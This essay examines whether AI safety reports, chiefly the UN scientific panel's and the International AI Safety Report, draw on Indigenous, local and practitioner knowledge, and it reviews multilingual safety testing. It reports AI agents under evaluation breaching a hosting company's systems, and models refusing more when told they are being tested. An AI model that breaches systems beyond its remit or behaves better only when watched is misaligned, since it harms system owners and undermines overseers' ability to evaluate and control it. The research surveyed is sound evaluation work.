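The Safety Report synthesises existing research but does not require it to be peer-reviewed. AI researchers often post papers online months before a journal or conference accepts them, so a report limited to reviewed work would be out of date when published. The January 2025 edition instead lists signs of a good source, including that it engages with earlier literature, explains its methods and limitations, and has been influential in the scientific community. A community group that documents how a chatbot fails in the group's language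 could meet most of these criteria but would have trouble showing scientific influence.

The 2026 edition also relies on material that outside scientists can't easily check. Some of its evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks comes from AI companies' own security analyses. Its scenarios for the coming years draw on new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and compares predictions.

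The UN panel's sources are more varied. Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) is a 58-page preliminary report with 386 references, including dozens of preprints, company safety policies, news articles and blog posts. It cites a blog post by Google's chief executive for the statement that AI developers use AI to generate 75 per cent of their new code. Its figure of 93 per cent accuracy for a health assistant comes from a trade magazine article about a Russian company's product. The IPCC's rules would exclude the blog post, and IPCC authors would have to defend the magazine article to reviewers.

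Even spoken testimony can be cited once someone has written it up. The panel cites a foresight study based on group sessions and interviews with more than 270 AI researchers from 36 countries. The study resembles the report of an IPBES dialogue workshop, but the panel cites no comparable exercise with communities that use AI systems or supply their data.

In both AI reports, authors may use unreviewed sources they think are credible and useful, so the rule on literature is not what keeps Indigenous and local knowledge out. Companies and research institutes write many such unreviewed sources, in English, and publish them where the authors will find them.

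### Forty experts and three months

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI grew out of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement that governments adopted in 2024. The General Assembly established the panel on 26 August 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms the following February. Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. The Assembly chose them for their "outstanding expertise in AI and related fields", a criterion broad enough to include people who aren't AI researchers. Bengio's co-chair, Maria Ressa, is a journalist from the Philippines who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

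The AI panel's 40 members are much more widely spread geographically than the Safety Report's writing team. Eight come from African countries, while the United States, China and Germany have two each. The panel is balanced by gender and covers all five of the UN's regional groups, but these are groups of states. A Māori or Sámi computer scientist would count towards the group for Western Europe and others, so the regional balance doesn't show whether any members are Indigenous. The panel's published list gives each member's country but doesn't record Indigenous identity. The Facilitative Working Group under the climate convention has a seat for each of seven Indigenous regions.

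The two bodies also overlap. Apart from Bengio, two of the UN panel's members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report, and the UN panel cites the Safety Report repeatedly. Agreement between the two reports is therefore not fully independent.

The UN panel first met in March 2026. Over the next three months it held a three-day meeting in Madrid and more than 60 online meetings. It released its preliminary report on 1 July because the report was meant to inform the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. By comparison, an IPBES assessment takes about three years.

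The panel defends this speed by describing an "evidence dilemma", in which it may be too late to act on a risk from AI by the time scientists have good evidence about it. Bengio and colleagues use the same phrase, and add that governments which act too early may lock in measures that don't work. The reports show how quickly such evidence ages. In February the Safety Report put weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more, and by July the UN panel's figure was over a billion.

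The three-month timeline reasonably excuses many of the preliminary report's omissions, and the panel presents the report as a foundation for wider consultation. Lack of time is a weaker excuse for the Safety Report. Its planning phase alone ran from February to July 2025, long enough for an online workshop like those IPBES holds during scoping.

### Seven domains, and no mention of Indigenous Peoples

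The preliminary report covers seven domains: the science of AI and its direction; its uses in science, health, education and agriculture; the economy; security, systems and the environment; human rights, information and democracy; culture, personal autonomy and child safety; and governance. Military uses are outside the panel's mandate. Several of these domains directly concern Indigenous Peoples, yet the terms "Indigenous", "local knowledge" and "traditional knowledge" do not appear in the report or in the titles of its references.

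The report is short, and the panel could easily have added a few words without changing anything, as happened in many chapters of the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report, so its treatment of related subjects is more informative than the count. The report names children, women and racial minorities among those whom biased AI can harm through discrimination. It cites the main UN treaty on civil and political rights and European human rights law, but not the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Its discussion of open-source models presents local communities as people who lack a skill and will need help to adapt and assess AI systems safely.

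The panel treats agriculture similarly. It describes how AI can combine data on weather, soil, pests and prices to warn farmers of trouble, and insists that such systems account for the circumstances of smallholders, who make up 84 per cent of farming households. But it doesn't discuss what smallholders know about their soil and pests, which is the kind of knowledge IPBES devised its procedures for.

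Languages get much more attention. People speak more than 7,000 of them, but developers train and optimise AI models for only a small fraction. The performance gap between the dominant languages and the rest is not narrowing. Models also produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. The panel gives examples from Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and, in text for patients about the treatment they had received, changed intravenous antibiotics to intravenous insecticides.

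This is strong evidence of a problem that many Indigenous Peoples share, but the panel's measurements tend to hide them. Its world map of AI resources scores each country by its best-served native language, and counts a widely used language such as English if at least half the population speaks it as a mother tongue. Australia is therefore scored on English, and the map can't show whether any Aboriginal language has usable data. The panel also reports that over 1,000 languages already have the social and digital foundations for inclusion. Many Indigenous languages have only a few thousand speakers and little text online, so most of them are probably among the other 6,000.

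As a remedy, the panel mainly proposes investment, public data sets and better tests. It adds that inclusion requires changes in who "develops, defines, owns, and governs" AI systems, which is close to what Indigenous organisations ask for. But a public data set is open to everyone, and a People that claims authority over its language may not want one. The report treats missing languages as a gap in coverage and does not discuss consent from the people who speak them.

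The panel acknowledges regional limits in its evidence. Research on the effects of AI comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings, and economic studies concentrate on large firms and formal jobs. Policy based on this work may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. According to the UN Conference on Trade and Development, which the panel cites, 118 countries take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

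The panel uses evidence from elsewhere when it has it. It reports that a programme in India screened more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and attributes the benefit to the care network that treated them afterwards. In Rwanda, community health workers responded well to an AI tool that translated to and from Kinyarwanda. A study in Kenya found better results from similar support in English. These cases show professionals using AI in particular places. The health workers' experience is a form of practitioner knowledge, although it reaches the report through researchers' papers.

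Some of this coverage seems to reflect who the panel's members are. Anna Korhonen of Finland co-wrote the study behind the figures of 7,000 and 1,000 languages. Tuka Alhanai of the United Arab Emirates led research on African languages that the report also cites, and Bilal Mateen of Pakistan led the Kenyan study. Coverage in the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report similarly tended to reflect who wrote it. A panel of 40 with one or two specialists in Indigenous knowledge might well have produced a different section on culture.

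### The brief on losing control

The UN panel may publish thematic briefs between its annual reports. It issued the first, as an advance unedited version, on 21 September 2026. The brief covers an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that the incident combined three conditions that researchers had warned could lead to people losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel concludes that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people can reliably control more capable ones.

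The brief is the closest the panel has come to AI safety in the sense used at Bletchley. Its lack of Indigenous knowledge is easier to understand given its subject, because the direct witnesses to a breach of computer systems are engineers and security staff. The brief does draw on practitioner knowledge by reviewing practices from other high-risk sectors. Qinghua Lu, a panel member from Australia, pointed to incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. People in those fields worked out many of these practices on the job, often after accidents.

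### What critics say about the UN panel

Most published criticism of the preliminary report concerns power and accountability in general. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) objects to the panel's definition of AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". OECD and EU definitions had already begun to leave out the people who design and train these systems, and Salvaggio argues that the panel's definition goes further. Because governments will use the report as a reference, the omission could carry over into their policies.

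The criticism applies more to the definition than to the report as a whole. Elsewhere the panel writes that private firms make many of the decisions about training data and safeguards, and Salvaggio acknowledges a passage that attributes harm to design and deployment choices. But the definition's wording matters for Indigenous Peoples. The panel describes models as learning from "human cultural traces" such as texts and images, which can include a recorded story or a dictionary that belongs to a People that never agreed to its use.

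The Manushya Foundation's *Statement on the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel* makes a different objection, that the panel is redundant because UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union already do the same work. The panel replies in effect that other efforts are limited by region, sector or lack of continuity, and that it is the only standing UN mechanism for regular scientific assessment of AI. This is a reasonable answer about its function, but it would be more convincing if the panel drew on those bodies' knowledge of communities as well as their statistics.

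Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that a body like the UN's AI panel needs political legitimacy as well as scientific credibility. Oweke gives climate and biodiversity as examples of what can happen when the two are in balance. Legitimacy here means that governments accept the result. The climate and biodiversity bodies had it for years before Indigenous organisations accepted their methods, and some of those organisations still don't.

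UN officials have acknowledged part of the problem. When the panel released its report, it said in a press statement that governments were working with evidence and perspectives that don't necessarily reflect local realities, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, who also coordinates the panel's secretariat, warned on a UN page about the launch that AI could leave communities "dependent on systems built without them in mind". Neither statement commits the panel to asking those communities what they know.

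### What Indigenous bodies have asked for

Indigenous demands on AI are mostly about how companies build it and governments regulate it. The UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues recommended in 2025 that Indigenous Peoples be meaningfully included in developing, governing and applying AI, according to a United Nations article published ahead of the International Day of the World's Indigenous Peoples. The article also mentions possible benefits, such as tools that help document endangered languages.

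At a United Nations panel discussion on Indigenous Peoples and AI, a speaker set out the main complaints. AI systems can be biased and misrepresent Indigenous knowledge. Developers take Indigenous Peoples' data without their free, prior and informed consent, and police or other authorities may use AI to watch and profile them. Indigenous Peoples are also excluded from the decisions. The speaker wanted governments to base AI governance on human rights standards, above all the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples.

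A commentary published by the United Nations (2026) on 3 September applies Indigenous data sovereignty to AI. It calls for Indigenous Peoples to have meaningful authority over how others develop and use AI systems that draw on their data, languages, knowledge or cultural materials. This extends the CARE principles' authority over data to the systems that people build from the data. The commentary gives two examples of work in this direction. Members of First Nations communities in Canada lead First Languages AI Reality, a speech technology project at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Speakers of Taiwan's Formosan languages record their own speech for Common Voice, a collection run by Mozilla.

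The first example comes from Mila, the institute that Bengio founded and where some of the Safety Report's secretariat work. The writers could have consulted people there with direct experience of building AI under Indigenous control.

None of these three statements includes a request for seats on the UN panel or a chapter in the Safety Report. Someone could still base such a request on the Declaration's provisions on UN bodies. That argument is stronger for the UN panel, a UN body whose mandate includes human rights and culture, than for the Safety Report, which a group of governments commissioned on the risks of the most advanced systems. The AI reports are also too new for any Indigenous organisation to know their procedures as well as the Inuit Circumpolar Council knows the IPCC's.

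The division of labour between the two reports widens the gap. The 2025 Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. In the foreword, Bengio explains that rigorous analysis is especially valuable there because so much is uncertain, and that a narrower report complements other efforts such as the UN panel's. The narrower scope sensibly avoids duplication, but bias, privacy and copyright are the subjects closest to Indigenous bodies' complaints. The UN report, which was supposed to cover the broader concerns, doesn't mention Indigenous Peoples.

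The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has an early opportunity to fill the gap. On its *Preliminary Report* page, the panel promises consultations and further briefs before its next annual report, which will inform a second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. Its suggested topics for the briefs include child safety, the environment, courts and financial markets. It plans to consult member states, outside experts and the scientific community, but doesn't mention Indigenous Peoples' organisations.

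## What does AI safety science miss that these methods could supply?

Neither AI report has asked Indigenous Peoples or local communities what they know, and it isn't obvious how much the writers would learn by asking. Hunters and herders help ecologists partly because they and their families have watched the same place for generations. Nobody has watched an advanced AI system for that long. The public began using chatbots in large numbers in late 2022. Companies now replace the models behind them every few months, so what people learn about one model may not be true of the next.

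People who use AI systems also have less access to the evidence than Barrow's whalers had. The whalers could cross the ice and see whales that government observers had missed, but the company that built an AI system holds much of the evidence about it, including its training data, internal test results and records of its conversations. If a chatbot gives a village nurse a strange answer, the nurse can't tell whether thousands of other people got the same one, and the company may change the system before anyone investigates.

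But the settings in which people use these systems are not new. In February 2026, research groups from Asia, Africa and Latin America launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI in New Delhi. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports an example from maternal health that Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave at the launch. In some local languages, the phrase for a woman's waters breaking literally means "thrown away water". A system that translates the phrase into English before judging its urgency could miss an emergency that a local midwife would recognise at once, without knowing anything about AI.

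Testers who work only in English miss the same problems, so more tests in English will not reveal them. The whale counters on the ice and in the aircraft likewise missed the same whales in 1978.

### Three kinds of safety question

Local or Indigenous knowledge is direct evidence of whether AI harms people in a particular language, community or place. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and cites one in which a model told Hausa speakers that toxic local products were safe. Someone who knows the products can spot that error, but a toxicologist abroad may not recognise their names.

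Data centres offer the closest parallel to ecology. They often use water for cooling, and people who have long fished a river or drawn from a well know its usual level. In early 2025 the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation in Alberta objected to Wonder Valley, a plan for a huge complex of data centres on its traditional territory, partly because of the water it would take. If the project goes ahead, members could use their knowledge of the river to tell whether its level has fallen. Working out how much of any fall the data centres had caused would also require rainfall records and the operator's figures for water use.

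Local knowledge can also suggest harms that nobody has thought to test for. At the New Delhi launch, Chenai Chair, of the Masakhane African Language Hub, said that a farming tool with a man's voice could increase violence against women in places with high gender inequality. Chair offered no measurements, so this is a hypothesis, but an engineer in another country choosing the tool's voice would probably not have thought of it.

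Other safety questions depend on values. Tests can estimate how often a medical chatbot makes a dangerous mistake, but they can't establish whether that rate is acceptable to people whose nearest doctor is a day's travel away, or who should decide on their behalf. In a 2020 position paper edited by Jason Edward Lewis, the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group offers principles for such choices. It asks designers to start from the needs of particular communities and to recognise that all computing technology is a product of some culture. A confidence level would make no sense for these principles, but an assessment can report who holds them and what would follow from adopting them.

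Indigenous and local knowledge adds little on some AI safety questions. To find out whether a model deceives its testers, researchers run controlled experiments, examine the model's internal workings and read records of what it did. Long experience of a river or a language doesn't provide this evidence or show whether a model could copy itself to another computer, so quoting an elder on either question would be tokenism.

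### What tests in many languages have found

Most experiments on local harm put the same requests to a model in several languages and compare the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports one such experiment by government AI safety institutes and similar offices from eight countries and the EU. The participating offices tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including French, Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to make a model break its rules. Native speakers checked the translations, and human annotators decided whether each answer was acceptable.

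On average, the annotators accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Every language came within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. The models did worst against attempts to make them break their rules. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to such attempts only about half the time. Both models protected privacy better in some other languages than in English.

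A third model graded the same answers, and its errors are the best case for involving people who know the language. Researchers often use a model as a judge because human annotation is slow and expensive. This model's grades differed from the human annotators' on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese and 15.0 per cent in Telugu. Its most common error was accepting an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful information.

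Place mattered as well as language. Canada's team translated its Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. The copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired in Canada in 2016, so a prompt about copying the poem no longer tested anything.

The exercise used a single run for most of its results and had few annotators for most languages. All ten languages have tens of millions of speakers, so the results provide little information about the much smaller languages that many Indigenous Peoples speak.

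Singapore's regional tests gave local experts an earlier role. In late 2024 the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries, according to its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*. Red teaming means trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. Before testing, the specialists held workshops to agree which biases mattered most in their own countries. India's group added caste to the list, and South Korea's added physical appearance. The specialists therefore helped define what counted as a failure, much as IPBES wants communities to help define the problem during scoping.

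They then spent half a day questioning four models as ordinary users would, without trying to trick them. They collected 1,335 biased outputs, 86.1 per cent of them after a single prompt. Prompts in regional languages produced 69.4 per cent of the total and English prompts the rest. Because these are shares of the failures found, they are weaker evidence of a language gap than failure rates would be. IMDA also acknowledges that the testers' own language skills influenced the split.

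A second challenge, in January 2026, measured how often attempts succeeded. More than 80 testers from 14 countries tried to make simulated AI applications leak secret information, doing the same seven tasks in English and in a regional language. In three of the four categories of attempt in IMDA (2026), the applications leaked more often in regional languages: 58.9 per cent of attempts against 48.2 in English, 52.5 against 21.6, and 47.3 against 46.3. In the fourth, they leaked more often in English, at 37.6 per cent against 26.3. Only two of these results clearly support the usual claim that safeguards are weaker outside English, and the size of the gap depends heavily on what the tester tries.

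### Why a low rate of harmful answers can mislead

Headline figures from multilingual studies need careful reading. For *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) wrote 500 prompts about subjects such as caste, religion and health, which native speakers translated into 12 South Asian languages. They tested ten models on all 6,000 versions, though newer models have since overtaken most of the ten. A judge model rated 18.7 per cent of the answers unsafe. A model's answers received the same label in every language for only 12.8 per cent of prompts.

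Agreement across 12 languages is a demanding standard, so the second figure is less alarming than it sounds. If each version independently received the usual label 84 per cent of the time, all 12 would match for only about 12 per cent of prompts. Some of the inconsistency also comes from the judge, which agreed only moderately well with human annotators. The study still shows that a model's answer to a question about caste can depend on the language of the question.

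Newer models do better, at least in widely spoken languages. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same safe and unsafe requests in English and ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa and isiZulu. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it handled risk and for the quality of its language.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
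|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 49.0 | 79.6 | 35.2 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The best model has almost closed its safety gap, but the smallest models still have very large ones. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, comes from the same company as the top scorer, which may have biased the scores. Vij and colleagues chose a judge from a different model family to avoid that kind of bias.

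Language quality matters because a model that can't write a language may fail to help a criminal for that reason alone. Azime and colleagues found many cases in which a garbled answer could pass for a refusal. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) found the same problem in four small models. Their rate of harmful answers fell from 64.3 per cent in English to 52.7 per cent in four lower-resource languages (those with little digital text). The drop may reflect poorer understanding, since the models identified what the user wanted in 99.2 per cent of the English requests but only 10.0 to 48.4 per cent of requests in those languages.

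The researchers checked 200 harmless answers from these smaller models in Chinese and Hindi and classed only 40 per cent as real refusals. In larger models, refusal was the most common reason for a harmless answer in every language. A smaller model's apparently good safety score may disappear as soon as the model learns the language better. Only someone who reads the language, or a judge that such a person has checked, can tell a refusal from gibberish.

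*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a much smaller test, which took two hours on a laptop. The test excluded requests for song lyrics because the model couldn't write fluent Yoruba lyrics, and that inability could have been mistaken for safety. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to none of the remaining 75 prompts in English, but to 35 of the 375 in five other languages (9.3 per cent). Results from one old model and five languages can't establish a general rate, but a university department or community organisation could run the same test in its own language because it needs so little time and computing power.

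A model built for a region can still be unsafe there. *IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar et al., 2025) found that models made for Indonesia often gave unsafe answers, especially in colloquial Indonesian and in local languages such as Javanese and Minangkabau. Training on examples that Indonesians had checked made the models considerably safer. Azime and colleagues also improved some models with their African data, although the effect varied by model and task.

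These studies used local knowledge to different degrees. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that translated English tests miss harms rooted in a culture, and call for communities to help collect the data. In AfriGuard, a language model wrote the scenarios and requests in English from a list of risks that two experts on AI governance in Africa helped shape. Three people from each country then checked whether the scenarios were realistic and culturally authentic. The researchers paid them more than the average daily wage and thanked them by name. But these reviewers mostly assessed what the model had already written about their countries, so the test could easily miss a harm that the model had left out.

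### The case against sorting the questions

One objection to dividing safety questions into three kinds is that language affects even the most technical ones. Many models can tell when someone is testing them, and may then behave better than they would in ordinary use. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, studied this in four open models, using 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages. When they told the models that a conversation was a safety test, refusals of harmful requests rose by 10.6 percentage points in English and by 14.4 in the Indian languages. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 1.1 points in English and by 4.5 in the Indian languages. Safety tests in Hindi or Tamil may therefore overstate a model's safety more than tests in English do.

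Something similar may happen inside the models. *AfriGuard* compares answers, while *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares the internal activity that accompanies a refusal. For most combinations of language and model, harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili produced less than 10 per cent of the refusal signal seen in English. The models seemed to represent the requests' meaning without connecting it to their safety training.

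Industry also treats language as relevant to the most severe risks. The Frontier Model Forum, which large AI developers set up, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and cyberattacks in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). The paper warns that safety training can be less effective in languages other than English, particularly those with few digital resources.

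These findings show that technical tests need people fluent in many languages. But fluency is different from Indigenous or local knowledge. A linguist from Nairobi or Leipzig with excellent Amharic could check whether a refusal makes sense without having any experience of a particular village or the authority to speak for it. Garg and colleagues found through an experiment that their models behaved differently when being tested, and native speakers helped by checking translations and labels.

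Participants at the IPCC's Reading workshop wanted the panel to formally recognise that all knowledge systems, "including mainstream sciences", reflect values, histories and geographies (Skea and colleagues). On this view, no safety question is purely technical, because someone has to decide what counts as harm or deception. In the multilingual exercise, for example, annotators found that models writing in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi avoided direct refusals, which would seem impolite. A tester who expected a blunt "no" might wrongly record such an answer as evasive.

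The objection also applies to whoever decides which questions are technical. If AI researchers decide this alone, they can exclude everyone else from the questions they consider most important. Nadasdy made a similar complaint about wildlife managers who kept the parts of a people's knowledge that suited them.

I would be a mistake to conclude that every kind of knowledge bears equally on every question.

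What counts as deception is partly a matter of judgement, but once testers agree on a definition, whether a model meets it is a factual question that experiments can answer. The sorting works better for particular claims than for whole subjects. A chapter on biological weapons, for example, might need a virologist to judge how dangerous an answer is, a Khmer speaker to judge whether it is understandable, and a public debate about how much risk to accept.

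### What people learn on the job

Practitioner knowledge is a better fit for AI than the analogy with ecology, because people can acquire it in months. For the Reading workshop, the IPCC sought people who had carried out climate policies, such as policymakers, NGO staff and community leaders. Participants wanted the category to include engineers and faith-based networks too. In AI, the closest equivalents are company staff, the data workers who label and grade material for training, and people who report incidents.

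Company staff see test results and near misses that outsiders don't, but they also have reasons to describe them selectively. Skea and colleagues report a similar concern in climate assessment. An AR6 author had asserted that only engineering companies could deliver solutions, and workshop participants took this as a sign that commercial interests can shape practitioner knowledge. They recommended reviewing the IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy and wanted assessments to acknowledge that people with practical knowledge can obstruct fair climate action as well as help it.

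The warning applies strongly to AI, where many employees own shares in the company whose product they describe. These interests can also keep people quiet. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and some feared losing their shares if they refused. That June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about risks.

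A statement that goes against the speaker's interest deserves more weight. At the New Delhi launch, Amir Banifatemi, chief responsible AI officer at the technology services company Cognizant, said that firms leave safety out of their financial planning and that "there is no penalty of not being safe". If someone in his position said that companies had safety under control, that claim would need much more support.

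Data workers know, for example, how vague the instructions for grading answers are and what graders do when they are tired or short of time. In 2023 *Time* reported that a contractor in Kenya had paid workers less than two dollars an hour to label violent and sexual text for OpenAI. In 2024 the Data Workers' Inquiry began publishing data workers' research on their own workplaces. Such accounts can explain why a model learned an unwanted behavior. But each worker sees only part of the process, and confidentiality agreements often prevent workers from comparing what they know.

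Incident reports gather experience from many users. The public AI Incident Database, started in 2020, collects cases mainly from news stories. It can show that a type of harm has happened, but not how often. It also tends to miss cases that no journalist covers, so it probably lacks much of the harm in languages with little news online. The Global South Network plans to help fill part of this gap by developing a classification of gender-related harms for a better reporting database.

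### Te Hiku Media's speech tools

Communities can also build AI systems themselves. Te Hiku Media, an iwi-owned (tribally owned) Māori broadcaster in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, wanted to transcribe decades of recordings of elders, many of whom had grown up speaking Māori. In 2018 it ran a competition in which about 2,500 people read phrases aloud, producing more than 300 hours of speech with matching text in ten days. Te Hiku used this speech to train a recognition system that is now 92 per cent accurate at transcribing Māori and 82 per cent accurate when speakers mix Māori and English.

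Te Hiku's rules for the data rest on *kaitiakitanga*, a Māori principle of guardianship. The organisation looks after the recordings for the people who gave them and doesn't claim to own them. Anyone who wants to use the data must ask, and the use must benefit Māori. The licence prohibits purposes such as surveillance and discrimination. In effect, it makes much of what is in the CARE principles a condition of using the data.

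Te Hiku decided against an open collection because large companies are best placed to exploit open data and could sell the language back to its speakers. It also turned down an American company that offered to pay people for recordings. Other communities have chosen differently, such as the Formosan speakers who contribute to the open Common Voice collection.

Te Hiku kept control of its own recordings, but this did not stop others from gathering Māori speech elsewhere. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition system trained on audio from the internet, including 1,381 hours labelled as Māori. That was more than four times what the 2018 competition had collected, but nobody had asked the speakers. Te Hiku objected that Māori had not agreed to this.

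For AI safety, the project is useful mainly as an example of how speakers of a small language can control the testing and improvement of a system that uses it. They can decide which mistakes matter, including mispronunciations that an outsider might not hear. The restrictions make it harder for outside researchers to check the results, as with the closed repositories that IPBES allows. The approach may also be hard to copy, because Māori is an official language of New Zealand and the government has supported Te Hiku's work with millions of dollars, which few other Indigenous organisations could expect.

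### When participation is for show

Researchers have criticised token participation in AI much as others have criticised it in environmental assessments. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing", in which a company uses consultation to make a system look fair. They pointed out that machine learning already depends on the participation of huge numbers of people, such as image labellers, who often receive little pay or recognition. Inviting a few more people to a workshop doesn't change the pay or recognition these workers receive.

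In *Power to the People? Opportunities and Challenges for Participatory AI* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues were more hopeful but shared the concern. They warned that companies could co-opt participation and that it can't replace democratic control. Their positive examples included Te Hiku and Masakhane, a network of African researchers who build tools for their own languages. In both, people from the language communities helped start the work and had a say in its aims. Most of Birhane's co-authors worked at Google or DeepMind, so this is also practitioner knowledge from people with an interest in the industry.

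Later studies largely confirmed the criticism. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. They found that most projects consulted people about limited aspects of a system and rarely let them share in the main decisions. The same year, Lara Groves and colleagues found little established use of public participation in commercial AI laboratories. The people they interviewed cited cost, weak incentives and worries about exploiting participants as obstacles.

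In one experiment, members of the public did influence a model. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI system. The researchers trained one model on the resulting principles and another on the company's own. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions, including disability, and performed about as well on language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its commercial model Claude, but the participants had no say over which principles the company kept.

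## What should an AI safety report adopt, and what should it avoid?

Anthropic asked the public to propose principles for its model, then decided alone which to keep. An AI safety report could easily gather local evidence and select from it in the same way. The climate and biodiversity bodies have tried practices that make this less likely. An annual schedule leaves time for only some of them, and they matter mainly where the report covers harm in particular languages, places or jobs.

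A new assessment can adopt such practices more easily than an old one. The IPCC's ground rules change only when its member governments agree by consensus, and SWP, a Berlin research institute on international affairs, expects consensus to be difficult even on a policy for the IPCC's own use of AI. The UN's AI panel has no plenary of governments that must agree on its rules. Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that the panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs must write its procedures from scratch. The International AI Safety Report's writers already control their own procedures.

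People planning a panel on antimicrobial resistance (AMR), the growing ability of microbes to survive drugs, face similar choices. For *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025) consulted 14 people who had worked in the IPCC or studied it. Their main advice is to design a panel together with the people who hold the relevant knowledge and those who must act on its findings. They add that the IPCC is still learning how to include Indigenous and local knowledge holders, and should itself learn from IPBES.

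### Before the writing starts

The scoping practice most worth copying is a dialogue with communities and practitioners before anyone settles the outline. The IPBES nexus assessment described its subject differently after such discussions, and the specialists in Singapore's tests added caste and physical appearance to the list of biases. Neither case had a comparison group, but an online dialogue needs only two half-days, repeated for different time zones, and a few weeks of preparation.

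Organisers should avoid asking for views on matters they have already decided. The 2026 Safety Report narrowed its scope to emerging risks after "extensive consultation", according to Bengio and colleagues. If that scope stands, anyone who spends a day arguing for a chapter on copyright will be wasting their time. The invitation should say which parts of the outline are still open. In the 2026 edition, the obvious candidates would have been the sections on reliability, manipulation, technical safeguards and society's resilience.

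A report should take author nominations from community organisations as well as governments. For the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report, only half of the developing countries' official contact points nominated anyone, compared with more than 90 per cent in developed countries. Hughes and colleagues report that some scientists from developing countries became authors through an NGO or an international organisation instead. One group at the Reading workshop wanted the IPCC's nomination form to include a box for Indigenous identity and another for cultural work alongside publications (Skea and colleagues). Adding the boxes would cost nothing, but authors without an employer to cover their time would need to be paid.

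Organisers should not judge participation by the list of authors. Hughes and colleagues found that some developing-country authors dropped out of IPCC chapters as the workload grew but were still listed. A safety report that counted authors this way would overstate how many people wrote it. It could instead briefly state what each person did.

Once a report has an outline, an open call can bring in evidence that the writers would otherwise miss, as it did for the IPBES Global Assessment. The AI reports could use such material immediately, since they already accept unreviewed sources. However, someone would have to read it all, and at an assumed hour each, the 1,199 documents that IPBES received would take one person about eight months.

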